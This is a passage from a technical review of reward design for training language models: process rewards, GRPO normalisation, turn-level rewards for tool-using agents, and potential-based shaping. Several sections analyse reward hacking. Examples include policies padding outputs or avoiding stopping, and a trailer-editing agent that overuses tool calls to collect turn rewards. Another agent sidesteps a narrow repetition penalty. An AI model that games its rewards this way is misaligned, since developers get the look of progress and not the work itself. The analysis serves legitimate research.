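Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, use the process reward model's step scores only when the correctness check finds that every answer in a group is wrong. If a group contains both correct and wrong answers, training is ordinary GRPO. If every answer is correct, the group provides no training signal, which they accept because the policy has already solved the problem. Every answer was wrong for 45.6 per cent of MATH problems before training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and still for 39.9 per cent after one pass of GRPO.

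The three methods therefore use quality or step scores in different situations.

| Group | *PAPO* | *PRPO* | *VeriGate* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some correct, some wrong | Correctness, plus quality among correct answers | Correctness and segment scores | Correctness only |
| All correct | Quality only | Segment scores only | No signal |
| All wrong | No signal | Segment scores only | Step scores only |

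In an all-wrong group, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and all later scores in that answer. It then normalises these sums by subtracting their average over every step in the group and dividing by their standard deviation.

The gate made the largest difference. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 10.0 per cent when the product of its step scores was the entire reward, and 26.7 per cent when that product counted only in all-wrong groups. VeriGate scored 27.8 per cent with the gate and 21.7 per cent without it, compared with 24.8 per cent for plain GRPO. For the 7-billion-parameter model, VeriGate raised the average from 42.0 to 43.6 per cent. The paper's headline gains of about 20 and 12 per cent are averages of relative improvements, and much of the first comes from one test on which the smaller model improved by 84 per cent.

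Agrawal and colleagues found that wrong answers with high step scores tended to have more words and more steps than other wrong answers. They do not report how VeriGate changed output length, and the smaller model could write only 512 tokens during training.

Its formula still favours long answers when every answer in the group is wrong. Suppose one answer has two steps, another has four, and every step scores 0.5. Adding the scores from each step to the end of the answer gives 1.0 and 0.5 for the short answer, and 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 for the long one. After normalisation, the first step gets −0.16 in the short answer and 1.72 in the long one. The last step gets −1.09 in both. Because that step contains the end-of-text token, training also discourages stopping.

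Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to all these sums, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the advantages. They present this as protection against one kind of reward hacking. But a process reward model that scores steps too high adds a constant to each step's score, not to each sum, so the proof does not cover the length incentive that the zero point creates. The gate confines this incentive to problems that the policy cannot yet solve.

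### Equal size without equal reliability

Dividing a reward by its standard deviation gives it the same spread as any other reward normalised this way, whether or not it measures anything useful. Tan and colleagues consider this convenient because it leaves no weight to tune. Their judge's scores seem useful enough to justify their influence. The judge agreed with the majority of three human graders on 94.6 per cent of 332 correct answers, and halving the weight of its scores lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

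They also tested a judge that gave each correct answer a random score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Separate normalisation gave these scores as much weight as a real judge's, and accuracy ended at 37.4 per cent, compared with 43.0 per cent for training on correctness alone.

Even a good judge can have too much influence over a single answer. Suppose seven of eight answers are correct, and the judge scores six of them 1 and the seventh 0.5 for leaving out a detail. After normalisation, the seventh answer gets 0.38 for correctness and −2.45 for quality, a total of −2.07. The wrong answer gets −2.65. Training therefore discourages the slightly incomplete answer almost as strongly as the wrong one, and would do the same if the judge had given the 0.5 by mistake.

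Finely graded scores make this worse. With pass-or-fail rewards and up to 16 answers, the standard deviation of a group containing both passes and failures is at least 0.24, as *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) notes, so dividing by it enlarges differences about fourfold at most. Graded scores have no such limit, so four answers that score 0.90, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.91 get the same advantages as four that score 0, 1, 0 and 1. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommendation system in which one person's vote out of 40 could count as much as a unanimous choice. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in GRPO's updates has a lower limit that rises as the rewards in a group become more alike.

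One remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), this raised the length-controlled win rate from 48.7 to 52.6 per cent when the final score came from a learned reward model. It made little difference when the score came from a correctness check. The remedy can also fail with two rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues dropped the division while training a model to call tools in a set format, and the model did not learn the format in any of five runs.

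Separate normalisation can let a minor reward outweigh correctness. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) calls this advantage priority inversion. Suppose one of eight attempts is correct but too long, and four of the wrong ones are within the length limit. Each short wrong answer gets normalised scores of −0.38 for correctness and 1 for length. The total is 0.62, so training reinforces the wrong answer.

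Their remedy shrinks the correctness advantage towards zero when the two signals disagree, but never changes its sign. With equal weights, the short wrong answers in this example get an advantage just under zero. The method then normalises the group again, which raises their advantage to about 0.31. The researchers prove that correct answers still rank above wrong ones, but training can make a wrong answer more likely. In their mathematics tests, average accuracy was 59.9 per cent, compared with 50.9 for GDPO and 53.4 before training. More outputs also stayed within the 8,000-token limit, at 87.6 per cent against 77.6 for GDPO.

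*DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward separately, then weights it by its spread within the group, so a reward that barely varies has little influence. On an 8-billion-parameter model trained for accuracy and short answers, this gave 47.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 46.3 for normalising the sum and 45.4 for separate normalisation with fixed weights. GDPO kept almost every answer short, but its accuracy fell from 33.3 per cent before training to 14.7 per cent. Separate normalisation alone cannot explain that fall, because the fixed-weight version did not lose accuracy in this way.

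Weighting by spread limits the effect of tiny differences between scores, but spread does not measure accuracy. A judge that scored answers at random between 0 and 1 would get more weight than an accurate judge whose scores differed only slightly.

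## What happens in long tasks with many tool calls?

When a language model works as an agent, each segment is usually a turn. In each turn, the model reads everything so far, reasons, and then either calls one or more tools or gives a final response that ends the run. It reads the tools' results on the next turn. Length is therefore measured in turns and tool calls as well as tokens. Developers limit all three because every turn takes computing time and adds to a history that must fit in the model's context.

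An overlong solution to a mathematics problem can still contain the right answer, but an agent that runs out of turns may leave nothing to grade. Suppose a run is limited to 100 turns, each turn that looks useful adds 0.02 to the reward, and finished work scores 0.7 on average. After 50 turns, an agent that delivers its work gets 0.7 more, while one that continues to the limit without delivering gets 50 × 0.02 = 1.0 more. The agent would get the most by collecting 49 more turn rewards and delivering on the last turn, but that requires an accurate count of the remaining turns and the ability to finish in one.

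### An agent that edits film trailers

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, measured this problem by training Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to edit film trailers. They built four types of task from real films and their trailers:

- Content Selection: choose the right clips from a pool of 21 to 36.
- Narrative Sequencing: put the chosen clips in order.
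- Rough Cut: decide where each clip starts and ends.
- Fine Cut: add dialogue, music and transitions, then render the video.

Training lasted 50 updates and used 716 tasks from 43 films. The 81 test tasks came from six other films, and the agent attempted each one four times. Runs could last at most 100 turns.

For the first two task types, the final score came from a program that compared the agent's choices with the real trailer. For Rough Cut, a similar comparison supplied 40 per cent of the score, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, supplied most of the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone judged Fine Cut. A run without a valid output file scored 0.

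A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged each turn three times. It gave +1 for new and relevant information or for an edit that demonstrably advanced the task, 0 for routine work, and −1 for errors. Zhao and colleagues averaged the three judgments and compared the result with the turns at the same position in other attempts at the task. Each token in a turn then received the advantage

(final score − group mean) / group SD + λ × (turn score − mean at that position) / SD at that position

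where SD is the standard deviation and the weight λ was 0.5. The two signals are therefore normalised separately. The table compares this fixed weight with the final score alone, and with a version that reduced the weight to zero during training.

| Training | Turns per run | Tool calls per run | Truncated runs (%) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 61.4 | 1.5 | 0.284 |
| Final score only | 45.1 | 52.2 | 0.3 | 0.413 |
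| Turn scores, fixed weight | 82.4 | 165.8 | 44.1 | 0.334 |
| Turn scores, weight reduced to zero | 56.9 | 99.5 | 6.2 | 0.447 |

With the fixed weight, the turn scores kept rising during training while the final score fell after update 30. The agent went on calling tools to gather evidence and often ran out of budget before it committed to a result. On Content Selection it scored 0.482, hardly better than the 0.478 it would have got by selecting every clip.

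A truncated run, meaning one that reached a limit on turns, context or output, doesn't automatically score 0, because the grader accepts any valid file the agent has already saved. Some truncated runs probably had saved a usable file. If they had all scored 0, the completed runs would have had to average about 0.60, far above the average for any other version.

### Why finishing looked worse than continuing

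The stopping condition for summed rewards does not apply directly to this design, because each turn gets credit for its own score but not for later ones, and the normalisation sets the average turn score at each position to zero. The incentive probably comes from comparing a turn that ends the run with turns that continue it.

Suppose that at turn 30, six of eight attempts inspect another clip and earn +1 for learning something useful. The other two give their final response, which earns 0 because an honest status report contains no new progress. After normalisation and weighting, the six inspections get 0.27 each and the two final responses get −0.81 each. If only one attempt finishes, its final response gets −1.24. Training then discourages finishing unless the completed work scores well above the other attempts. Zhao and colleagues do not report turn scores for final responses, so this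 explanation remains untested.

The judge's rule against repetition was also narrow, applying only when the agent ran the same shell command three turns in a row and got the same output, with evidence that the work was redundant. An agent could avoid the penalty by looking at slightly different frames each time. The agent viewed 84 images per run with the final score alone and 144 with the fixed weight.

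Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent first learned useful habits from the turn scores, such as looking at the footage before editing it, and later overused them until it ran out of budget. This explanation fits the training curves and is compatible with a penalty on finishing.

### Reducing the weight during training

To keep the early benefit, Zhao and colleagues left the weight at 0.5 until update 20 and then reduced it along a cubic curve:

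λ = 0.5 × [1 − (u − 20) / 10]³

Here u is the update number. The weight is 0.0625 at update 25 and zero from update 30 onward, so the last 20 updates use the final score alone. The next table gives the score for each type of task, followed by the average number of turns.

| Task type | Final score only | Fixed weight | Weight reduced to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | 0.821 (34.8) | 0.482 (70.4) | 0.804 (31.6) |
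| Narrative Sequencing | 0.500 (32.3) | 0.46 (84.6) | 0.552 (52.5) |
| Rough Cut | 0.356 (37.7) | 0.276 (85.1) | 0.348 (54.3) |
| Fine Cut | 0.201 (65.4) | 0.239 (84.9) | 0.293 (75.7) |

The 0.46 for Narrative Sequencing is calculated from the overall score and the other three types.

Fine Cut, the longest type of task, accounts for nearly nine tenths of the net gain over the final score alone. Narrative Sequencing improved by 0.052, and the other two types got slightly worse. So for tasks of 30 to 40 turns, the final score alone did about as well, and it doesn't require judging every turn.

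Zhao and colleagues offer a reason for the difference. In the untrained model's attempts at Fine Cut, the judge rated 17 per cent of turns as good and 36 per cent as bad. On the other three types, it rated 43 to 55 per cent as good and 9 to 12 per cent as bad. A final score gives every turn in a run the same credit, so the model should learn less from it when good and bad turns are mixed.

Some of the gain could instead come from edits that Gemini models tend to score highly. Fine Cut is the only type whose final score comes entirely from a Gemini model, and a second Gemini model scored the turns. Human ratings of the finished videos would help separate the two explanations.

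The remedy also did not return runs to their earlier length. Twenty updates after the turn scores disappeared, the agent still made almost twice as many tool calls as the one trained on the final score alone. The extra turns accompanied better work on Fine Cut, but on Rough Cut the agent took 17 more turns per run without doing better work. It also wrote 1,035 characters of reasoning per turn, compared with 618, although the turn judge was not given the reasoning and so could not have rewarded its length directly.

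Each method had only one training run, and the reduced-weight run started from the fixed-weight run's checkpoint at update 20. Zhao and colleagues chose when to reduce the weight after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong. Plotting the turn scores and the final score separately would not have revealed the problem early enough, because the final score started to fall only after update 30. By then, the reduced-weight run had already stopped using turn scores.

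Dense guidance can also make runs too short. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained the policy without rewards. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote advice for each turn, which a frozen copy of the starting model received but the policy did not. The policy learned to match the frozen copy's token probabilities. Runs shrank from 41.7 turns to 11.8, and the overall score fell to 0.044. When the frozen copy received reference answers instead of advice, runs averaged 41.1 turns and the score was 0.277, close to the untrained model's. The advice produced much larger training updates, but the experiment did not establish whether their size caused the drops in run length and score.

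### Counting the final score once per turn

Run length can also distort training when the only reward is a final score. Some agent-training software repeats a run's final score once for each turn before calculating the group's mean and standard deviation, which gives longer runs more weight in both.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) derives the effect for runs that score 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let q be the fraction of runs that succeed, and let d be the average length of failed runs divided by that of successful ones. The mean reward is then

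q / (q + (1 − q)d)

If half the runs fail and failed runs are twice as long, successful runs contain only a third of all turns. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 0.5 when each run counts once but 0.33 when each turn counts once. Counting by run gives successes an advantage of 1 and failures −1, while counting by turn gives 1.41 and −0.71. In general, if failed runs are d times as long as successful ones, counting by turn multiplies positive advantages by √d and divides negative ones by √d.

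Each token in a long failure therefore receives a smaller penalty than it would if every run counted once, so training discourages long failures less strongly. The study does not isolate the effect of the normalisation change on run length.

### What happened to tool use

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a tool for running Python code. The only reward came from a correctness check. Accuracy on test problems rose to 39.0 per cent at update 200, then fell to 26.6 per cent by update 500, below the 35 per cent of a reference model that did not use tools.

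| Measure | Updates 1–200 | Updates 201–500 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that used a tool (%) | 67.8 | 72.1 |
| Tool calls that ran successfully (%) | 69.4 | 48.4 |
| Calls per successful run | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Calls per failed run | 1.13 | 2.03 |

Failed runs thus grew longer even though individual turns earned no reward. Including the final turn without a tool call that every run had, failed runs averaged 3.03 turns in the later period and successful ones 2.16. That ratio of 1.4 would multiply positive advantages by about 1.18 and negative ones by 0.85, a smaller change than in the example above.

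This rescaling doesn't explain why tool calls got worse. The researchers then added up the advantages of all tool-call tokens. They proved that, with turn-weighted normalisation, a group's total is negative exactly when its failed runs contain more tool-call tokens per turn than its successful ones.

For example, suppose a successful run has 5 turns, a failed run has 10, and both use 40 tool-call tokens per turn. The successful run contributes 200 × 1.41 = 283 and the failed run contributes 400 × −0.71 = −283, so the total is zero. If the failed run uses 60 tokens per turn, it contributes −424 and the total falls to −141. Training then discourages tool calls on balance, including calls that worked. If each run counted once, the total would be −200 even with 40 tokens per turn in both runs. Counting by turn therefore reduces how much long failures discourage tool calls.

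In the experiment, failed runs used 24 more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones during the first 200 updates, and 122 more after that. The total credit for tool calls was negative in 80.8 per cent of training batches. Most of these negative totals depended on averaging the loss over all tokens, which gives long runs more weight. If every run had equal weight, the total would have been negative in only 8.2 per cent of the same batches.

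Retries made failed runs longer. At update 500, the agent called a tool again on the next turn 89 per cent of the time when its first call failed, compared with 12 per cent when the first call succeeded. If the final answer was wrong, training penalised every retry, even one that fixed the error.

These findings suggest a cycle in which bad calls lead to retries, retries lengthen failed runs, and longer failed runs bring more penalties for tool calls. Those penalties should make tool calls rarer, but the agent used tools slightly more often as training went on, while the share of calls that ran declined. The measurements do not establish that negative credit caused this decline.

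The researchers' remedy has three parts. It raises the advantages of tool-call tokens until their average in a group is no longer negative. It encourages the agent to start a call when runs with tools have done better on the same problem than runs without them, and discourages it when they have done worse. It also retrains the model on tool calls from earlier successful runs. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 39.9 to 43.5 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 28.6 to 33.2 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Removing any one part lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 3 points. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* does not compare run lengths with and without the remedy, so it is unclear whether failed runs became shorter.

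### A cap on the total turn reward

*Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* reverses the order that Zhao and colleagues used. Training uses only the final score for the first 50 updates, then adds turn rewards. These rewards come from rules that check the agent's intermediate output. For research questions, one rule checks whether quoted evidence appears in the source. For mathematics, another checks whether the stated equalities hold.

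The turn rewards in one run can never add up to more than 1, however many turns it has. The combined reward is

w × final score + (1 − w) × total turn reward

A longer run can still help the agent reach the cap if the extra turns pass more checks.

After the first 50 updates, the method draws w at random between 0 and 1 for each group of attempts. When w is below 0.5, a wrong answer that earns the full turn reward scores higher than a correct answer that earns none. For example, when w is 0.3, the wrong answer scores 0.7 and the correct answer scores 0.3. These are extreme cases, but the cap alone does not guarantee that correct answers rank first.

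On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, a 4-billion-parameter model answered 57.7 per cent correctly after training on the final score alone. Adding the rule-based turn rewards gave 60.2 per cent, and adding scores from a language-model judge gave 58.3. In a separate test, the turn rewards were based on how the agent's evidence compared with passages that people had marked as relevant. Training on these rewards and the final score gave 61.4 per cent, but training on these rewards alone gave 47.3, hardly better than the untrained model's 46.8.

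These are all accuracy results. The researchers acknowledge that their tasks were short, so it is unknown whether the cap would prevent the kind of truncation Zhao and colleagues saw.

### Turn rewards without a correctness check

Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, trained search agents without telling them which answers were correct. The agent attempts each question several times, and a second model groups answers that mean the same thing. Each group gets a weight based on how many attempts reached it and how well the retrieved documents support it. That weight serves as the final score, so a common wrong answer can still earn a reward.

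A turn earns a positive reward when it raises the policy's probability of the answer that the run eventually gives, and a negative reward when it lowers that probability. When the rewards are summed, the intermediate probabilities cancel, so the raw total does not depend on the number of turns.

The normalisation brings back a length incentive. The method averages the reward per turn across all attempts at the question, then subtracts that average from each turn's reward before adding up an attempt's rewards. If two attempts have the same total before the subtraction, this favours the shorter one when the average is positive and the longer one when it is negative.

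In PURE, a similar subtraction led the policy to write its whole solution as a single step. An agent is less able to do this because it must end a turn to see a tool's result, though it can sometimes put several calls in one turn.

Hu and colleagues report run lengths that fit this incentive. Their agents searched more at first, then settled at fewer searches than agents trained with two other methods that used no correct answers. Hu and colleagues' agents also gave shorter responses and reached the length limit less often. The researchers interpret this as less redundant searching. They show the changes as training curves and do not test whether the normalisation caused them.

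The accuracy gains were small. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the 4-billion-parameter model matched the reference answer 36.0 per cent of the time. The better of the two other methods scored 35.3 per cent, and GRPO with correct answers scored 37.1 per cent. Accuracy fell to 35.1 per cent when the researchers summed the turn rewards and gave every token in a run the same credit. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 38.8 per cent, the same as GRPO with correct answers.

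## Can intermediate rewards be added without changing which output is best?

Intermediate rewards can change which output is best unless they add up to the same total for every output to a given prompt, regardless of length. In the 1999 paper that traced looping agents to badly designed bonuses, Ng and colleagues gave a general method for constructing rewards that meet this condition.

### Rewards that cancel

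The recipe starts with a potential, a function Φ that gives a number to every partial output. The potential could estimate the chance of success or count finished subtasks, but the proof works for any function. When a new segment turns the text s into s′, the policy receives the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose an output has n segments, s₀ is the prompt alone and sₙ is the finished output. Discounting the shaping rewards and adding them up gives

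[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. If all finished outputs have a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the prompt. The return of every output to that prompt therefore changes by the same amount, and the same output still has the highest return.

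Here is an example without discounting, in which the third segment is padding.

| Point in the output | Potential | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0 | |
| After segment 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| After segment 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| After segment 3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| End of output | 0 | −0.6 |

The shaping rewards add up to zero. The padding earns none because it leaves the potential at 0.6, and the total would still have been zero if the policy had stopped after the second segment. The shaping also doesn't favor stopping or continuing at any point. After segment 2, the remaining shaping rewards add up to −0.6 whatever the policy writes next. Gao and colleagues' Delta rewards cancel in a similar way but leave the first step's score, which can differ between outputs.

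Ng and colleagues also proved that only rewards equal to the difference in a potential are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged in every environment. In language models, a reward can have this form and still change which output is best. Text only grows, so the policy never returns to an earlier partial output, and any reward based on the text so far can be written as the difference in some potential. For example, a flat bonus of 0.08 per segment is the difference in a potential equal to 0.08 times the number of segments. It still rewards length because that potential is not zero at the end. Subtracting the total bonus when the output finishes would make it neutral.

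### Why the potential must be zero at the end

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that shaping can change which outcome an agent prefers if final states have nonzero potential. In one example, an agent can finish in either of two states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Starting from a potential of zero, the agent receives a shaped reward of 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it prefers the state with no reward whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.1.

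Ng and colleagues required shaping rewards to be zero in goal states when there is no discounting. Grześ points out that this is not enough, because the goal's potential also enters the reward for the step that reaches it. Grześ earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on that last step, but this also fails. In the table above, it would remove the −0.6 on that step and leave the policy with 0.6.

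If the potential stays at 0.6, the shaping acts as a second final score, including any length bias in the potential. For example, if a scorer's rating of a partial answer rises by 0.02 with every segment, however little the segment adds, an answer with ten extra segments finishes 0.2 higher.

Grześ also notes that any state where an attempt stops counts as an ending, even if the attempt only ran out of time. So a language model's output also needs a final potential of zero when it is cut off at the length limit. If the training code subtracts the 0.6 only when the policy emits the end-of-text token, an output that reaches the limit keeps its bonuses, which rewards the policy for never finishing.

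### What timing alone can do

Neutral shaping does not change the differences between outputs' total rewards, so it can help only by changing when rewards arrive. With no discounting, the return from any point onward equals the final score minus the potential at that point, which has the same effect as subtracting a baseline. When training uses complete returns, neutral shaping therefore leaves the average update unchanged, and the only possible benefit is less noise. This benefit is greatest when the potential predicts the final score well.

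Neutral shaping has no effect in standard GRPO, because subtracting the group mean removes any amount that all the outputs share. It also can't help the policy choose between continuations on a problem it never solves. If every final score is 0, the return from a given partial output is −Φ(s) whichever segment comes next, so every continuation has the same return.

PPO can gain more in practice, because its prediction network starts out inaccurate and its advantage estimate gives more weight to nearby rewards. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) cites an earlier proof about simple agents that store a separate prediction for every state. It shows that shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as using that potential as the starting value of the predictions. The choice of potential can therefore speed up learning or slow it down, since training has to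 correct bad starting values.

### Spreading the score by attention

Developers can also keep the total reward unchanged by dividing the final score among the output's tokens instead of adding to it. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) do this in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with a method called Attention Based Credit (ABC). ABC uses the reward model's attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each token when it computes the score. It averages the weights in the last layer and rescales them to add up to 1 over the output. If the score is 2 and a token has a weight of 0.3, that token receives 0.6. The reward model already computes these weights, so ABC adds almost no computation.

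The claim that ABC is potential-based shaping does not hold. Chan and colleagues make the claim, and Cao and colleagues repeat it, although Cao and colleagues consider attention weights only a rough guide to importance. The proof uses a potential equal to the final score multiplied by the sum of the weights so far. A potential must depend only on the partial output, but both the score and the weights depend on the finished output. This potential also equals the full final score at the end, when it should be zero.

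As a result, the formula in the proof counts the final score twice, once spread over the tokens and once at the end. Doubling every score doesn't change which output scores highest, but it halves the relative strength of the KL penalty, which changes the best policy when training includes that penalty. The experiments used a version that leaves each output's total reward unchanged. This is enough to keep the best output the same, without relying on potentials.

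Even when two outputs have the same total reward, ABC can lead PPO to favour the longer or shorter one. PPO credits each token with the rewards from that point onward, and under ABC, later text changes how much reward earlier tokens receive. Suppose the score is 1 at any length and the weights are even. If the policy ends its output at token 100, the end-of-text token gets 0.01. If it writes another 100 tokens, those tokens share 0.5, and the first 100 tokens' share falls from 1 to 0.5. Both outputs total 1, but the update at token 100 favours continuing. If the score were negative, the update would favour stopping. This follows from the formulas, but nobody seems to have measured it.

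Chan and colleagues compared ABC with the usual single score and with spreading the score evenly. The table gives the average reward during training.

| Task and model | One score at the end | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA (7 billion parameters) | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

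On film reviews, ABC reached ordinary training's best reward in fewer than half as many steps. The difference on summaries was within the margin of error. On dialogue, spreading the score evenly, without using attention, gave most of the benefit. A language-model judge preferred the ABC dialogue model's answers to the ordinary model's 69 per cent of the time.

Chan and colleagues also fixed the length of the film reviews at several levels, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. Training on a single final score became unstable as the reviews got longer, while every method that spread the score across tokens remained stable, including the one that spread it evenly. Since spreading the score evenly adds no information about which tokens mattered, much of the improvement must come from giving the reward sooner. Because the lengths were fixed, this test could not show whether ABC changes output length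 when the policy is free to vary it.

### Scoring the unfinished answer

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, read the reward model's output after every token and reward the change:

reward for token t = R(prompt, output up to t) − R(prompt, output up to t − 1)

For example, suppose the reward model gives 0.2 for the prompt alone, 0.9 after the first sentence, 0.7 after the second and 1.1 for the finished answer. The rewards for the three sentences are then 0.7, −0.2 and 0.4. They add up to 0.9, which is the final score minus the 0.2 for the prompt.

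Unlike ABC, this is exact potential-based shaping. The potential of a partial answer is its score, and the potential of the finished answer is zero. The last reward is then the ordinary final score minus the potential just before it. Each reward depends only on the text so far, so later text can't reduce the credit given to earlier text. Li and colleagues give an equivalent justification, noting that the leftover term depends only on the prompt and so can't change which policy is best.

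They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer questions. The table gives the average score from the reward model, then the percentage of comparisons with the starting model that GPT-4 judged each trained model to have won and lost.

| Base model | Score before training | PPO | PPO with ABC | PPO with RED | Won / lost, PPO | Won / lost, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.85 | 1.46 | −0.43 | 3.48 | 33.5 / 31.5 | 59.5 / 20.5 |
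| Llama 3 | 2.51 | 3.97 | 2.48 | 5.63 | 38.0 / 25.5 | 44.5 / 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.01 | 4.16 | not tested | 4.50 | 28.5 / 22.0 | 33.5 / 28.5 |

RED raised the reward for all three models but improved their outputs less consistently. On these questions, GPT-4's judgments showed a clear improvement only for LLaMA, the oldest. For Llama 3, wins exceeded losses by 12.5 points with PPO and 13.0 with RED, and for Qwen2.5 by 6.5 and 5.0. On summaries, RED raised the margin from 15 to 33 points for LLaMA and from 31 to 44 for Qwen2.5, but lowered it from 59.5 to 57 for Llama 3.

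ABC did worse than plain PPO here, contrary to what Chan and colleagues found. Li and colleagues suspect that attention weights don't capture what determines the reward model's score. The tasks and reward models also differed between the two studies, so neither result shows how well ABC works in general.

RED depends on the reward model giving sensible scores to unfinished answers. When a policy trained in a similar way lost to their main one, Qiu and colleagues attributed the loss to scoring errors on unfinished text. This is compatible with RED's results, because Li and colleagues compared RED with a single final score, not with a model trained on segments. They also added random noise to the token rewards and adjusted the last reward to keep the total the same. RED still did better than the single score, even when the noise was as large as the spread of the rewards. Neutrality limits the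 harm from such errors, since they cancel by the end of the output.

### Rewards for progress

Some methods give up exact neutrality to get a signal that an exactly neutral reward can't provide. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) add a progress bonus to a correctness check. They divide a model's reasoning into blocks at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which mark a change of approach. To measure progress, they interrupt the reasoning after a block and have the model give its best answer so far. The bonus for a block is how much it changes the chance that this answer is correct.

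If that chance is 0.2 at the start and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 after three blocks, the bonuses are 0.3, 0 and 0.4. Their sum is 0.7, the final chance minus the initial chance. The final potential isn't set to zero, so this sum acts as a second final score, but it measures nearly the same thing as the correctness check. A block that brings the answer no closer gets no bonus, so padding doesn't increase the reward as long as the estimates are accurate.

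The bonus can distinguish between two successful outputs when one makes steady progress and the other reaches the answer by chance after unproductive steps. Qu and colleagues used it to train three reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose over the starting models by two to three times as much as it did with GRPO. The new models also used tokens about 1.5 times as efficiently as those trained with GRPO and 5 times as efficiently as the starting models. The accuracy figure is a ratio of two gains, so it could be large even if both gains were small. Still, most methods that shorten reasoning reduce accuracy somewhat, and this one improved both accuracy and token efficiency.

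In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) deliberately use intermediate rewards that can change which output is best. A language model extracts the intermediate results, or points, from a worked solution, such as the lemmas in a proof. The potential is the number of points the output has reached, and each segment of the output earns the increase in potential it produces. Because a policy may find a different route to the answer, a point also counts as reached once the output has reached everything that depends on it. An output that reaches the correct answer therefore gets credit for every point, whatever route it took.

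A failed output keeps the points it earned. If the potential were zero at the end, the output would lose them, and a group in which every attempt failed would again give the policy no training signal. Fu and colleagues prove that the best policy is the same as under the correctness check, as long as some policy solves the problem with probability 1. Without that assumption, it can differ. Suppose a problem has ten points. A risky method solves it 30 per cent of the time and otherwise earns no points, while a safe one never solves it but always earns five. The risky method averages 3 points and the safe one 5, so training would favour the safe method even though it never solves the problem.

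The points do little to encourage padding, because each counts only once and the total can't exceed the number of points in the worked solution. The policy might still produce a longer output in an attempt to earn another point, which is often what the developer wants on a hard problem.

The method is meant for long tasks, where complete successes are rare. If a policy has an 80 per cent chance of passing each point, it passes 20 in a row about 1.2 per cent of the time and 40 in a row about 0.013 per cent. Fu and colleagues prove that when only complete success is rewarded, the update's signal-to-noise ratio shrinks with the square root of the probability of complete success, so going from 20 points to 40 cuts the ratio by a factor of about nine. If the policy instead receives a single reward at the end equal to the share of points it passed, doubling the number of points cuts the ratio by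 a factor of only about 1.4. Rewarding each turn separately does better still, and when the points are independent, the ratio improves as the task gets longer.

In experiments on artificial tasks, such as solving several arithmetic puzzles in one attempt, the number of attempts standard GRPO needed grew exponentially with task length. Training with intermediate rewards converged faster, and the difference grew with task length. On mathematics problems that the starting model almost never solved, training with only a correctness check produced no progress, while training with intermediate rewards improved results when the model had a larger token budget at test time.

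### Predicted length as a potential

A potential can measure length without rewarding it. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict how much text is still to come, expressed as a number between −1 and 0 that rises as the end approaches. With one of their settings, an output with 1,000 tokens left should get about −0.95, and one with 100 left about −0.26. They point out that this number could serve as a potential, with the value at the end set to zero.

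Suppose the prediction is −0.95 for the prompt, −0.80 after one segment, −0.90 after a second that opens a new line of argument, −0.26 after a third and 0 at the end. Without discounting, the shaping rewards are 0.15, −0.10, 0.64 and 0.26. Their total is 0.95 for every output to that prompt, including one ten times as long. Shaping therefore doesn't favour shorter outputs overall, even though the policy loses reward whenever it moves further from finishing. A developer who wants shorter outputs has to penalise length directly. Zhang and colleagues distinguish such a penalty from shaping because it changes the objective.

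They list this as a possible use but did no reinforcement learning. Their experiments use the predictions to steer a model's choice of tokens while it writes, so it is unknown whether a length potential would help training. The potential would give a policy information about how close it is to finishing, but not about whether its answer is right.

### What breaks the cancellation

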